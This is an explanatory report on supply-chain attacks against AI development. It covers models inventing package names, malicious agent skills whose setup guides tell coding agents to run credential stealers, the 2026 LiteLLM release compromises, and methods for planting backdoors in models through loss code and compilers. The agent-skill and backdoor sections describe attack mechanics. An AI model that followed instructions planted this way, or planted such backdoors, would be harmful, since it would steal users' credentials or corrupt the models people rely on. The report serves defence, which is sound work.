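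Those models are now two years old or more. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, and the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones. (Earlier versions of the paper gave 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted some correct code as mistakes.) The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov counted names in install commands and import statements rather than asking the models to list packages. The study also didn't test agents that look packages up before installing them.

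Small models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, invented about 25% of the Python packages they named. Looking up relevant real packages and adding them to the prompt cut this to 11.5%. A hospital might well run a small model on its own computers to keep patient data in the building, and would then face rates of invented packages closer to those of 2024.

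An invented name does no harm until somebody registers it. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of the 25 carried malware. Researchers may have registered others as a precaution. Each of the five models invented the same 104 of these names, and a list of the 104 accidentally became public, but they were no more likely to be registered than the rest. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a small or moderate increase.

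These figures give a rough idea of the hospital team's risk. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of the answers in Churilov's test contained an invented package name. If 1% of those names have since been registered, about one answer in 3,000 to 4,500 points to a package that now exists, and not all of those packages are malicious. The real risk could be higher, because an attacker would pick the names that models repeat most often. At least 23 names that the models suggested had already hosted malware, which the registries later removed.

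Checking that a package exists, the obvious defence, fails as soon as the attacker registers the name, as Spracklen and colleagues point out. The check then makes the malicious package look approved. A list of packages the team has already chosen works better, and a dependency cooldown can also help.

### Skills that turned malicious

Developers also extend their agents with skills, which are folders of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, for a particular job. Public registries distribute skills much as PyPI distributes packages. Unit 42 explains that a malicious skill doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the agent carries out the skill's instructions using the developer's logins.

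In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported an attack campaign that used copies of the skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to an account that created a lookalike GitHub organization on July 2. By July 5 its skills, still exact copies of the real ones, were on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attacker added malicious instructions on July 11, after the skills had begun to gain installs and a reputation.

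The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task, so a reviewer who read only that file would have found nothing wrong. The harmful part was in a separate setup guide, which the agent would open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. The guide's normal-looking installation steps included a command that downloaded and ran a program. That program searched for SSH keys, cloud logins, package-publishing tokens and the settings of AI coding tools, and sent what it found to the attacker.

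By August 2 the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs across the copied skills. That figure doesn't measure victims, because one person may account for many installs, some installs took place before July 11, and many agents would never have opened the setup guide. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people lost credentials.

The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within one hour, whereas the altered skills stayed up for about three weeks. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, so the delay was in detection. Scanners have been refined for years to detect malicious code, but an instruction for an agent to run an installer looks much like ordinary documentation. Even after the skills are removed from the registry, users still have to delete installed copies themselves,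 according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

Other skill registries have had the same problem. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) identified 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, a marketplace for the agent OpenClaw, and 824 among more than 10,700 by mid-February. The malicious share fell from 12% to about 8%, but was still far above the estimate in the previous section of roughly 1% for new PyPI projects.

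### Which defences would have worked

Narrow permissions would have stopped both of the 2025 attacks early. Nx's repository still used an old GitHub default that let automated jobs write as well as read. If those jobs had been read-only, the command in the pull request's title could not have started the publishing pipeline. The Amazon attacker needed a token that could change the extension's code. A team can limit its agent the same way by giving it a separate account that can reach only one repository and cannot publish packages or manage cloud servers. Keys held by agent services need the same limits, since the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with a key leaked from an agent platform.

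An agent's own permission settings protect less than limits that the operating system or cloud provider enforces. The Nx malware was already running on the machine and started the AI tools with their permission prompts switched off, which would not have removed those outside limits.

An isolated workspace is a container or virtual machine that holds the project but not the developer's home folder or keys. Inside one, the Nx script would have found few secrets and probably no GitHub login to upload them with. Amazon Q's deletion instruction, had it worked, would have wiped a disposable copy of the project. The editor and its extensions have to run inside the workspace too, or an extension like Nx's can still install malware outside it. Malicious files can also leave the workspace with the project. If the tensorlake worm wrote its settings files into the hospital's repository, an engineer who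 later opened the project on an ordinary laptop would run them there. Blocking most network access makes it harder to send out stolen data, but the agent may need the network to install packages or reach its model.

How well an approved list protects a team depends on what the team approves. A list of package names would have included Nx, and a list of publishers would have included Amazon. A list of exact versions and hashes would have kept out the malicious Nx releases until someone updated it. Similarly, a team that approved the Paperclip copies of skills on July 5 and saved those files would have kept harmless instructions, while a team that approved the name would have received the July 11 changes. Lists of approved commands are harder to get right, because most people would allow search commands like those in Amazon's 2025 bulletin without asking.

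The remaining safeguard is to ask a person for approval. In June 2026 Amazon disclosed a flaw in the software beneath its coding assistants that could let a specially prepared project run commands from its configuration files when opened. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), the attack worked only if the user agreed to trust the project when asked. Editors ask this about harmless projects too, and a developer who has just downloaded a project to work on it will nearly always say yes. Agents make the problem worse because they ask for approval so often. Someone who has already approved dozens of harmless commands that day is unlikely to read the next one carefully, and may turn the prompts off.

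The solution is for agents to ask for approval much less often. An agent that works in an isolated workspace with few permissions can run tests and edit files there without approval, because a mistake would do little damage. The team can then require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that reach outside the workspace, such as adding a dependency, sending data to a new address or publishing a release. Nx takes this approach by requiring manual approval for each release, and an engineer can reasonably examine a few releases a week. But the engineer has to look at what changed. Tensorlake's malicious files were in the repository under a maintainer's name for about a day before the release, and someone who checked only the version number would have approved them.

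## The LiteLLM release compromises of March and October 2026

In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular Python package for using language models. In March they stole the project's publishing token and used it to upload the malicious files. In October an attacker made the project's own pipeline build, sign and publish the malware, even though LiteLLM had added several defences since March.

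Every model provider has its own request format. LiteLLM accepts requests in OpenAI's format and translates them for more than 100 services, so a team can switch models without rewriting its program. Companies also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that forwards all their requests to models. The gateway stores the company's keys for each provider in a database and tracks what each team spends. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, points out that anyone who breaks into the server can get the keys to every model account it uses. If the hospital team added a tool that drafted pathology reports through such a gateway, the server would also handle the text of every draft.

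Criminals use stolen keys to run models at the owner's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. They don't always need malware to do this. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) reports a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, where nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. But a malicious release can also reach gateways that are properly secured. According to PyPI, LiteLLM is installed 15 to 20 million times a week. Some of its users never chose it, because tools for building AI agents install it as a transitive dependency.

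### From the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM in March

LiteLLM's build pipeline automatically ran Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. A scanner only needs to read the code, but a program in a pipeline can usually also read the credentials available to the job it runs in.

Attackers stole a privileged access token from the Trivy project in late February, according to a timeline by Robert. Aqua Security disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but the attackers still had a way in. Aqua Security (2026) lists "incomplete early containment" as one stage of the attack. On March 19 the attackers released a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also changed the tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. Aqua removed the malicious files about three hours later. On March 22 the attackers put two more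 versions on Docker Hub, a public store of containers. Neither had a matching release on GitHub (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trivy Supply Chain Attack Expands With New Compromised Docker Images*, 2026).

A tag is a movable label on a version of some code. A pipeline that fetches a component by its tag gets whatever version the tag points to at the time, so attackers who can move the tag can change what thousands of pipelines run without modifying the pipelines themselves. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security company Xygeni, reports that LiteLLM's pipeline hadn't pinned Trivy to a fixed version. The pipeline ran a malicious copy of Trivy, which stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. If that was the copy from March 19, the stolen token kept working for more than four days.

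At 10:39 UTC on March 24, the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. They uploaded version 1.82.8 13 minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code in 1.82.7 was in a gateway file and ran only when a program loaded that file, while 1.82.8 also had a startup file that ran the code whenever Python launched. Both versions searched for SSH keys, cloud logins, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. The code on GitHub was clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

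The attackers made a mistake that exposed the malware. Its startup file launched another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and so on until the machine crashed. The security company Trend Micro thinks the theft might otherwise have gone unnoticed. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that someone using the project owner's account closed the public GitHub discussion as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots flooded it with comments. According to Proulx (2026), the attackers also used a compromised GitHub account to make 70 of the company's private repositories public.

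Accounts of the March attack disagree about its date and length. Those that give March 27 have probably confused LiteLLM with Telnyx, which, according to Datadog, the same attackers compromised three days after LiteLLM. LiteLLM's notice says the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, whereas Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says about three hours. Forty minutes can't be right, because PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. The best figure is PyPI's, since PyPI itself quarantined the package, 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload.

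In that time people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, which would be about 258,000 over the period. Roughly 46% of installs therefore fetched whatever version was newest. Most of the others had presumably pinned an older one. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because its developers had pinned its dependencies.

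In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials at more than 2,500 organizations and in hundreds of thousands of build pipelines, according to *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026). The estimate covers those who could have lost credentials, not just confirmed thefts. It includes more pipelines than PyPI counted downloads. One download can serve several pipelines if a company keeps a local copy, but the difference is still a good reason not to treat the estimate as a number of victims. Some harm did follow, in a breach at Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers.

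LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline within a week, making the changes Dholakia lists in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. It moved scans and tests to isolated environments and releases to a separate repository, which made it harder for a compromised scanner to reach anything needed for publishing. It also replaced the stored PyPI token with trusted publishing, began signing its container images, and blocked changes to a version's Docker Hub tag after release.

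### An unrevoked key and the October release

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is LiteLLM's account of the second attack. It replaces the company's first updates, some of which were wrong about how the attacker got in.

On May 27 someone at LiteLLM put a settings file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's copy of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. The team quickly noticed, overwrote the file's history and decided to revoke the exposed keys, but nobody revoked the master key.

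The agents needed GitHub access to propose code changes. The team had given them an unrestricted token from the account that owned the company's GitHub organization. On October 10, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took this token. GitHub often asks owners to confirm their identity again before they make a sensitive change, but not when they use this kind of token.

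The attacker could now change every LiteLLM repository. They added branches to several internal ones, with automated jobs that sent out any secrets they could read. These secrets included logins to other internal systems and the tokens of two engineers who could approve changes. The attacker searched the other systems mainly for keys to AI providers.

The attacker next targeted the repository that LiteLLM had set up for releases after March. They proposed a change that would make the release process fetch the package's code from a repository they controlled. LiteLLM's repository had strict rules on who could approve changes, and the proposal failed. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off those rules and made the change.

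The last obstacle was LiteLLM's rule for approving releases. Normally, an engineer had to start a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had tokens from two engineers and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Relaxing the rule made the attack easier to hide but probably didn't determine whether it succeeded, because, as Jensen and Wang admit, someone with the owner's token could have removed the old rule.

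Version 1.107.0 came out at about 11:40 UTC (4:40 a.m. in California) on October 21. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze the release at 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

This time users of the official images were at risk, because the release process had also published malicious images and moved general tags such as "latest" and "main-stable" to them. The March ban on changing version tags couldn't prevent this, since 1.107.0 was a new version and "latest" has to move with each new version. Customers using LiteLLM's private enterprise registry weren't affected.

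### What the October malware did

The attacker had added one line to the package's build settings, which copied three extra files into every wheel. Two of them ran at startup, and Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), traces the theft to these two files. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites that analysis in reporting that the code ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. The standard installer, pip, is itself a Python program, so a victim who used it to install a clean version would have run the malware again. PyTorchKR therefore tells people to delete the malicious files first.

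The malware collected much the same secrets as in March, along with browser passwords, the logins of AI tools such as Claude and Cursor, and the table of provider keys in a LiteLLM gateway's database. It encrypted all of this properly before sending it, so victims of LiteLLM 1.107.0 can't work out what the attacker took from recorded network traffic, as victims of torchtriton could. On Linux and macOS, the malware also started a hidden program that fetched new code from the attacker every hour, according to *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026). The program repeated the theft each time, so replacing stolen passwords without removing it would have been pointless.

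Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin. Some went to mirrors and automated caches, so fewer than 49,000 machines ran the malware. The rate was about 475 downloads a minute, compared with about 780 in March. The rate may be lower because more teams were pinning versions or waiting to update, but LiteLLM's total traffic may also have changed, and the two counts come from different sources.

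Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Anyone who learned of the attack when PyPI froze the release had less than three hours to revoke their keys before this testing began. As of October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

### What a signature or an attestation proves

The malicious October images had valid LiteLLM signatures. After building each image, LiteLLM's pipeline signed it with a private key using Cosign, a free tool. In October the attacker controlled what the pipeline built, and the pipeline signed it as usual. Checking the signature would have confirmed that an image came from LiteLLM but would not have revealed the malware.

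This had happened before on a larger scale. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, attackers altered the company's network-management software during the build. SolarWinds signed the altered software, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it.

Trusted publishing works in three steps:

1. The project's owner tells PyPI which repository and which automated workflow may publish the package.
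2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement that names the repository and the workflow.
3. PyPI compares the statement with the owner's settings and, if they match, issues a token that expires after 15 minutes.

This would have stopped the March attack as it happened, because LiteLLM's pipeline would have had no long-lived PyPI token for Trivy to steal. It didn't stop the October attack, because the statement was true. The right workflow was running in the right repository, and PyPI couldn't detect that somebody had changed which code the workflow fetched.

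Since November, LiteLLM has signed its images in a similar way, which its developers call keyless signing. The pipeline proves its identity to a certificate authority, gets a certificate that lasts a few minutes, signs the image and throws away the key, so there is no stored signing key to steal. Each signature goes into a public log. The check that LiteLLM recommends, as it appears in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), requires the certificate to name the release workflow on the main branch of the release repository, which the attacker altered in October. If LiteLLM had already been using keyless signing, the malicious images would almost certainly have passed this check.

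The value of a provenance attestation depends partly on how hard it is to forge. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades this. At build level 1, the project publishes a record of how it built the file, but anyone who tampers with the build could fake it. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so an attacker can't write one on a laptop. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the project's build steps, so that malicious code inside the build can't forge the record either.

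In March, a user who required a level 2 record from LiteLLM's pipeline would have rejected both malicious versions, because the attackers uploaded them themselves. The user would also have rejected every genuine version, because PyPI only accepts attestations from projects that use trusted publishing, and LiteLLM adopted it after the attack.

In October even SLSA level 3 wouldn't have been enough on its own. The attacker didn't need to forge a record, because the real pipeline ran the build and would have produced an accurate one. LiteLLM keeps its code in one repository and its release workflow in another, so a record that named only the workflow's repository would have looked normal. If the record had also named the source of the code, it would have shown an unfamiliar repository, and an automatic check for the usual one would have failed. SLSA's build levels don't require a complete list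 of everything the build fetched, so a project can reach level 3 without recording where its code came from.

Newer versions of SLSA have a separate set of levels for how a project controls changes to its source code. The highest level requires two people to review each change. The levels also provide for a signed record of which rules were in force when a change went in. If LiteLLM's release repository had published such records, users who checked them could have seen that somebody had switched the rules off. Few users of open-source packages check anything like this today.

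Comparing the package with its public source would have exposed both attacks. In October, Singh compared every file in the source distribution with LiteLLM's repositories. The commit tagged as 1.107.0 contained the version number 1.108.0, and the released files matched a later commit, apart from five edited files and the attacker's additions. Four of the five edits also appear in genuine releases, so the comparison takes some judgement. A tool that flagged every difference would have flagged clean versions too, and people would soon have ignored it. Still, after the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 older PyPI releases with their source and found that they all matched. Doing this for every new release, on a system the release pipeline can't control, would be a better use of effort than adding another signature.

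### Controls for each link

The table gives the control that would have broken each link, and includes some that LiteLLM has since adopted.

| Attack | Link | Control that would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| March | Attackers kept their access to Trivy after March 1 | Revoke every credential the stolen token could reach, all at once |
| March | LiteLLM's pipeline ran the altered Trivy | Pin the scanner to a hash instead of a movable tag |
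| March | Trivy could read the PyPI token | Run scanners in a job that has no publishing credentials |
| March | The stolen token could publish from anywhere | Trusted publishing |
| October | The master key still worked in October | Revoke it and test that it fails, or give it an expiry date |
| October | The agent platform held the owner's token | Give agents their own account, limited to proposing changes in a few repositories |
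| October | Jobs on new branches could read other secrets | Release secrets only to approved jobs on protected branches |
| October | The owner's token could switch off the approval rules | Keep the owner account for rare administrative work, with a hardware key and no stored tokens |
| October | Two stolen tokens could start and approve a release | Require approval from a physical device |
| October | The pipeline built code from the attacker's repository | Compare the package with the official source before publishing |
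| Both | Users installed the release within hours | Pin versions and hashes, or wait a few days before updating |

Someone with the owner's token could have undone several of the October controls, including the device approval and the limits on secrets. A source comparison would also fail if it ran in a repository where the owner could delete it. The most important controls are therefore those that would have kept the token from the attacker. They were also easy to adopt, because an agent that proposes code changes doesn't need permission to switch off approval rules.

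Every organization needs somebody who can change its rules, but it can make those changes slower and more visible. For example, a change to the approval rules could trigger a message to every maintainer and take effect only after a day. This would probably have exposed the October attack, since the attacker used the engineers' tokens for the release partly to avoid leaving suspicious entries in the logs. But it would also delay legitimate changes in an emergency.

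### Revoking credentials

Both attacks depended on an earlier leak that the victim knew about but hadn't fully dealt with. Aqua replaced credentials on March 1 but missed some access. LiteLLM removed its settings file in May but left the key working.

Removing a leaked key from a repository does little good. GitHub can keep an overwritten commit for a long time, and anyone who knows its hash can open it. Jensen and Wang's post links to the overwritten commit from May. Automated programs also search new public code for keys, often within minutes. A team should assume that someone has copied the leaked key, and should revoke it.

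Teams put off revoking keys because it can break things. An engineer first has to find every program that uses the key and give each a new one, and nobody may remember them all. Keeping a list of where each credential is used helps, and trying the old key after revoking it helps even more. If someone at LiteLLM had tried to log in with the master key on May 28, they would have found that it still worked. Expiry dates limit how long a forgotten key stays usable. If the master key had lasted at most 90 days, it would have stopped working by August 25, more than six weeks before the attacker used it.

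The order of recovery steps also matters when an attacker is already inside. If a team replaces its credentials one by one, the attacker can use an old one that still works to read the new ones. After the October attack, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organization except one account that it was confident the attacker hadn't touched, and only then began to restore access. It also began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier, including those it had no evidence the attacker had taken. This is disruptive for a company but reasonable after two attacks in seven months.

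A signing key is harder to revoke than a password because trust in it is set on users' machines. LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on October 23, according to its incident reports. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* explains that users still need the old key to check images from before October 21. If the attacker had copied the old key, they could have used it to sign a new malicious image, and a machine that still trusted the key for all releases would have accepted that image. LiteLLM publishes a list of the releases each key signed, so users can accept the old key only for the releases it signed.

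### What users could do themselves

The people who installed LiteLLM could decide how long to wait before installing a new version, although they couldn't revoke its keys or choose who approved its releases. PyPI stopped both attacks in under three hours, so even a one-day cooldown would have protected everyone who used one. It would have worked equally well against a stolen token and a hijacked pipeline, because it doesn't depend on knowing who made the release.

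The drawback of waiting was unusually clear in October. LiteLLM was due to disclose an unrelated vulnerability on October 27, less than a week after the attack. A team with a three-day cooldown would have had to wait until October 30 to install that day's fix, unless its tools recognized it as a security update. For a gateway that is open to the internet and holds many keys, it would be better for an engineer to read about the fix and install it by hand the same day. A gateway that only the hospital's staff can reach could more safely wait.

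Some teams don't need LiteLLM. In May, attackers published a malicious version of the AI company Mistral's Python package for using its models. LiteLLM's gateway connects to Mistral but was unaffected, because its developers had written their own requests to Mistral's service instead of installing the package. A hospital that uses a single model provider can likewise write its own requests to that provider instead of installing LiteLLM, though it would have to rewrite some code if it changed provider.

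## Training code and compilers that plant a backdoor in a model

Comparing a package with its public source would have exposed both LiteLLM attacks. But the comparison assumes that anything harmful in a program also appears in its source code, and this isn't always true. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, pointed out that whoever controls the compiler can add a backdoor during the translation, so that it appears in no source code at all. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to do it:

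1. Change the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles Unix's login program, it adds code that lets the attacker in.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds both changes to the copy.
3. Compile this source once, install the result, and put the original source back.

Anyone who later rebuilds the compiler from its clean source has to use the altered compiler, and so gets another altered one. Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that nobody ever detected the alteration. A set of online notes, *Trusting Trust*, reports that somebody noticed it because a mistake made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself.

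Wheeler's dissertation gives a way to catch the attack with a second, unrelated compiler. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler normally compiles itself:

1. Compile the suspect's source with the unrelated compiler. The result has different machine code from the suspect, but it should behave the same way because it comes from the same source.
2. Use that result to compile the suspect's source again.
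3. Compare the new result with the suspect, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler contains no hidden code, the two files are identical, because two compilers with the same behaviour have translated the same source. Hidden code makes the files differ, unless the unrelated compiler happens to add the same code. The unrelated compiler can be slow and basic, since it only has to compile one program correctly.

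Wheeler demonstrated this on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and got an exact match. Earlier attempts had failed because of a harmless quirk in GCC's build process, which copied one library from the first stage instead of rebuilding it, so the result mixed the output of two compilers. A match shows only that a compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

Training a model is a bit like compiling a program. The data and training code are the source, and the weights are the machine code, which is hard for people to read. An attacker can therefore try Thompson's trick on the training code, or on the compiler that prepares the finished model for use. But Wheeler's defense requires two runs to produce identical files, and two training runs usually don't.

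### A backdoor in the loss calculation

A training program repeatedly runs the model on a batch of examples, calculates the loss (a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are), and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted backdoors by changing only the code that calculates the loss. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. An attacker who had altered a package could therefore put a backdoor in the hospital's classifier even if the slides never left the building.

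For each batch, the altered code calculates the normal loss. It also makes copies of the examples, adds the trigger to them, labels them as the attacker wants, and calculates a second loss on these copies. It then returns a weighted sum:

combined loss = a × main-task loss + b × backdoor loss

The rest of the training program reduces the loss as usual. The poisoned examples exist only in the computer's memory, so the stored dataset still has the right hash.

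If b is too small, the model won't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model will do badly at its intended task and somebody may investigate. An attacker who controlled the training could find good values by experiment, but a blind attacker can't, so the code calculates a and b while it runs, using the multiple gradient descent algorithm. For each loss it calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the model's weights change. It then picks the non-negative a and b, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible.

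Suppose the two gradients are at right angles, with length 1 for the main task and length 3 for the backdoor. The squared length of the combination is a² + 9b², which is smallest at a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. A small step in the resulting direction reduces both losses by the same amount, even though the backdoor's gradient is three times as long.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the attack on several tasks. The "before" figures are for models without the backdoor.

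| Main task | Trigger | What the backdoor does | Main-task accuracy, before and after | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | Answers "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 99% |
| Recognizing objects, pre-trained model | One pixel | Answers "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 99% |
| Recognizing objects, pre-trained model | A toy in the photo | Answers "hen" | 69.1%, 68.7% | 99% |
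| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | Adds or multiplies the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 95% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | Identifies four people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 62% |
| Judging film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answers "positive" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 98% |

The film-review backdoor is worrying because any review that mentions Ed Wood, a director famous for terrible films, triggers it, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the input.

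The automatic balancing helped only a little in the number-reading task. Giving each loss the same fixed weight produced 94.5% accuracy on the main task, compared with 96.0% for the automatic method, and the backdoors worked nearly as well. The paper's text puts the main-task gain at 3% or more, but its figures show about 1.6 points. Fixed weights would probably have been good enough for this attack, although they may do worse on other tasks.

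The attack also slows training, because the model processes additional examples. The attacker can reduce the slowdown by altering only a tenth of the batches, or by waiting until the loss has nearly stopped falling. A team would notice it only if it knew how long training should take on its own hardware.

### Defences against altered training code

The same paper tests the attack against three defences. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes a model give one particular answer to every image, since a very small patch is probably a trigger. SentiNet looks for a region of the image that controls the answer. To get past both, the attackers added a third term to the combined loss, which trained the model to look normal to the detector. Gradient shaping limits how much any unusual example can influence training, which works against a few poisoned files but not against code that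 adds the backdoor loss to every batch. The backdoor worked at least 99% of the time against all three defences, and main-task accuracy fell by no more than 0.9 points. The attackers knew which defence they faced, so a detector they hadn't prepared for might do better.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the computational graph, the record of every operation that leads from the input to the loss. Calculating a backdoor loss requires running the model again, which adds operations to the graph. An expert would check and sign the graph of the honest code, and the training program would compare its graph with the signed one at every step.

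This assumes the attacker controls only the loss calculation. The malware in the torchtriton and LiteLLM packages ran with all the user's permissions, and code like that could also switch off the graph check. The check is better suited to catching a bad contribution to a shared project, including one from [an employee or trusted maintainer](#).

Unlike Thompson's backdoor, this one is in the source code, so a careful reviewer can find it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular PyTorch projects checked only the dimensions of the loss, not its value. Checking the value on a few known examples would be better, but it could miss an attack that starts only after the loss has fallen, because a test that uses an untrained model would produce a high loss and leave the malicious code inactive.

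### A compiler that adds the backdoor

Many teams run a trained model through a deep-learning compiler, such as Apache TVM, which turns the model into fast machine code for a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM so that it added a backdoor to the models it compiled. The backdoor is a small piece of code that checks the input for a trigger and, if it finds one, replaces the model's answer with one the attacker chose.

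A backdoor that a compiler adds doesn't exist until the team compiles the model, so checking the training data or the original weights can't reveal it. Retraining doesn't help, because the compiler will add the backdoor again. Testing the compiled model probably won't reveal it either, because researchers have designed triggers that are very unlikely to turn up by accident.

In an image, the trigger is a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, each with three colour values. Each value either matches a base colour or differs from it by one step, which is too little for a person to see. The 300 values allow 2^300 possible patterns. In text, the trigger is the spacing between repeated uses of a word such as "and". The researchers' example has seven gaps of up to nine words or word fragments each, which allows about 4.8 million combinations, and the chosen one doesn't occur in Wikipedia. A defender who guessed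 the scheme could try every text combination in about 80 minutes at a thousand a second, but couldn't possibly try every image pattern.

The attack worked every time in the tests and didn't reduce accuracy. The backdoor is ordinary code that the model doesn't have to learn, which helps explain both results.

Clifford and colleagues describe three ways a victim could end up with such a backdoor. The victim might download a model that someone else has compiled, install a ready-made compiler without checking it, or use an official compiler whose developers have accepted a malicious contribution. Reading the compiler's source code would help mainly in the last case. The researchers also examined a backdoored language model with Ghidra, a tool for analyzing machine code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, including calls to functions with suspicious names. Someone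 who knew what to look for could find it, but an attacker who distributes the compiled model can remove the names.

Another possible defence is to run the model twice, once with a little random noise added to the input. The noise should destroy the trigger, so very different answers would suggest a backdoor. This doubles the computation, and a more robust trigger might survive the noise. Clifford and colleagues conclude that people who use models in safety-critical work should reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they can't verify.

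Wheeler's idea is more practical for compiling than for training, because the same weights, compiler and settings can usually produce the same file. The hospital team could build the compiler from its source on a separate machine, compile the classifier there, and compare the two files. Downloading the same ready-made compiler onto both machines would not expose a backdoor, since both files would contain it and match. Some compilers time several versions of an operation and keep the fastest, so the team would have to save those choices and reuse them.

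### Backdoors that an honest compiler activates

An attacker may not need to alter the compiler. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) made models that behave normally until an official, unmodified compiler processes them.

Compilers speed models up partly by combining operations. For example, a compiler might replace ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are equal in algebra, but a computer rounds after each operation, so it can get slightly different results from them. Chen and colleagues first measured these differences in ordinary models, using three compilers and 100 test images for each model. The outputs changed by less than a millionth, and no model's answer changed for any image.

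The attack amplifies this tiny difference until it changes the model's answer. The attacker designs a trigger that produces unusually large values in the model's first layers, then finds a threshold that these values cross in the compiled model but not in the original, and builds it into the weights. The model then applies an activation function, which in many models turns every negative number into zero, so values just below the threshold become zero and values just above it pass through. Finally, the attacker trains the later layers to give the chosen answer whenever a value passes through.

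Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers on ordinary processors and GPUs. The trigger did no better than chance before compilation, but afterwards it worked 96.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and compiler. Four backdoor detectors rated the uncompiled models about as normal as clean ones. The altered models were up to about three percentage points less accurate than clean models, but someone who had downloaded only the altered model would have no clean model to compare it with.

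The attacker can also make the backdoor work with only one combination of compiler and hardware. In one model, the backdoor succeeded 99.8% of the time when PyTorch's compiler prepared the model for a GPU, and about 11% of the time, or roughly chance, in the five other combinations. A team that tests its model with a different compiler from the one it uses in the hospital could therefore miss the backdoor.

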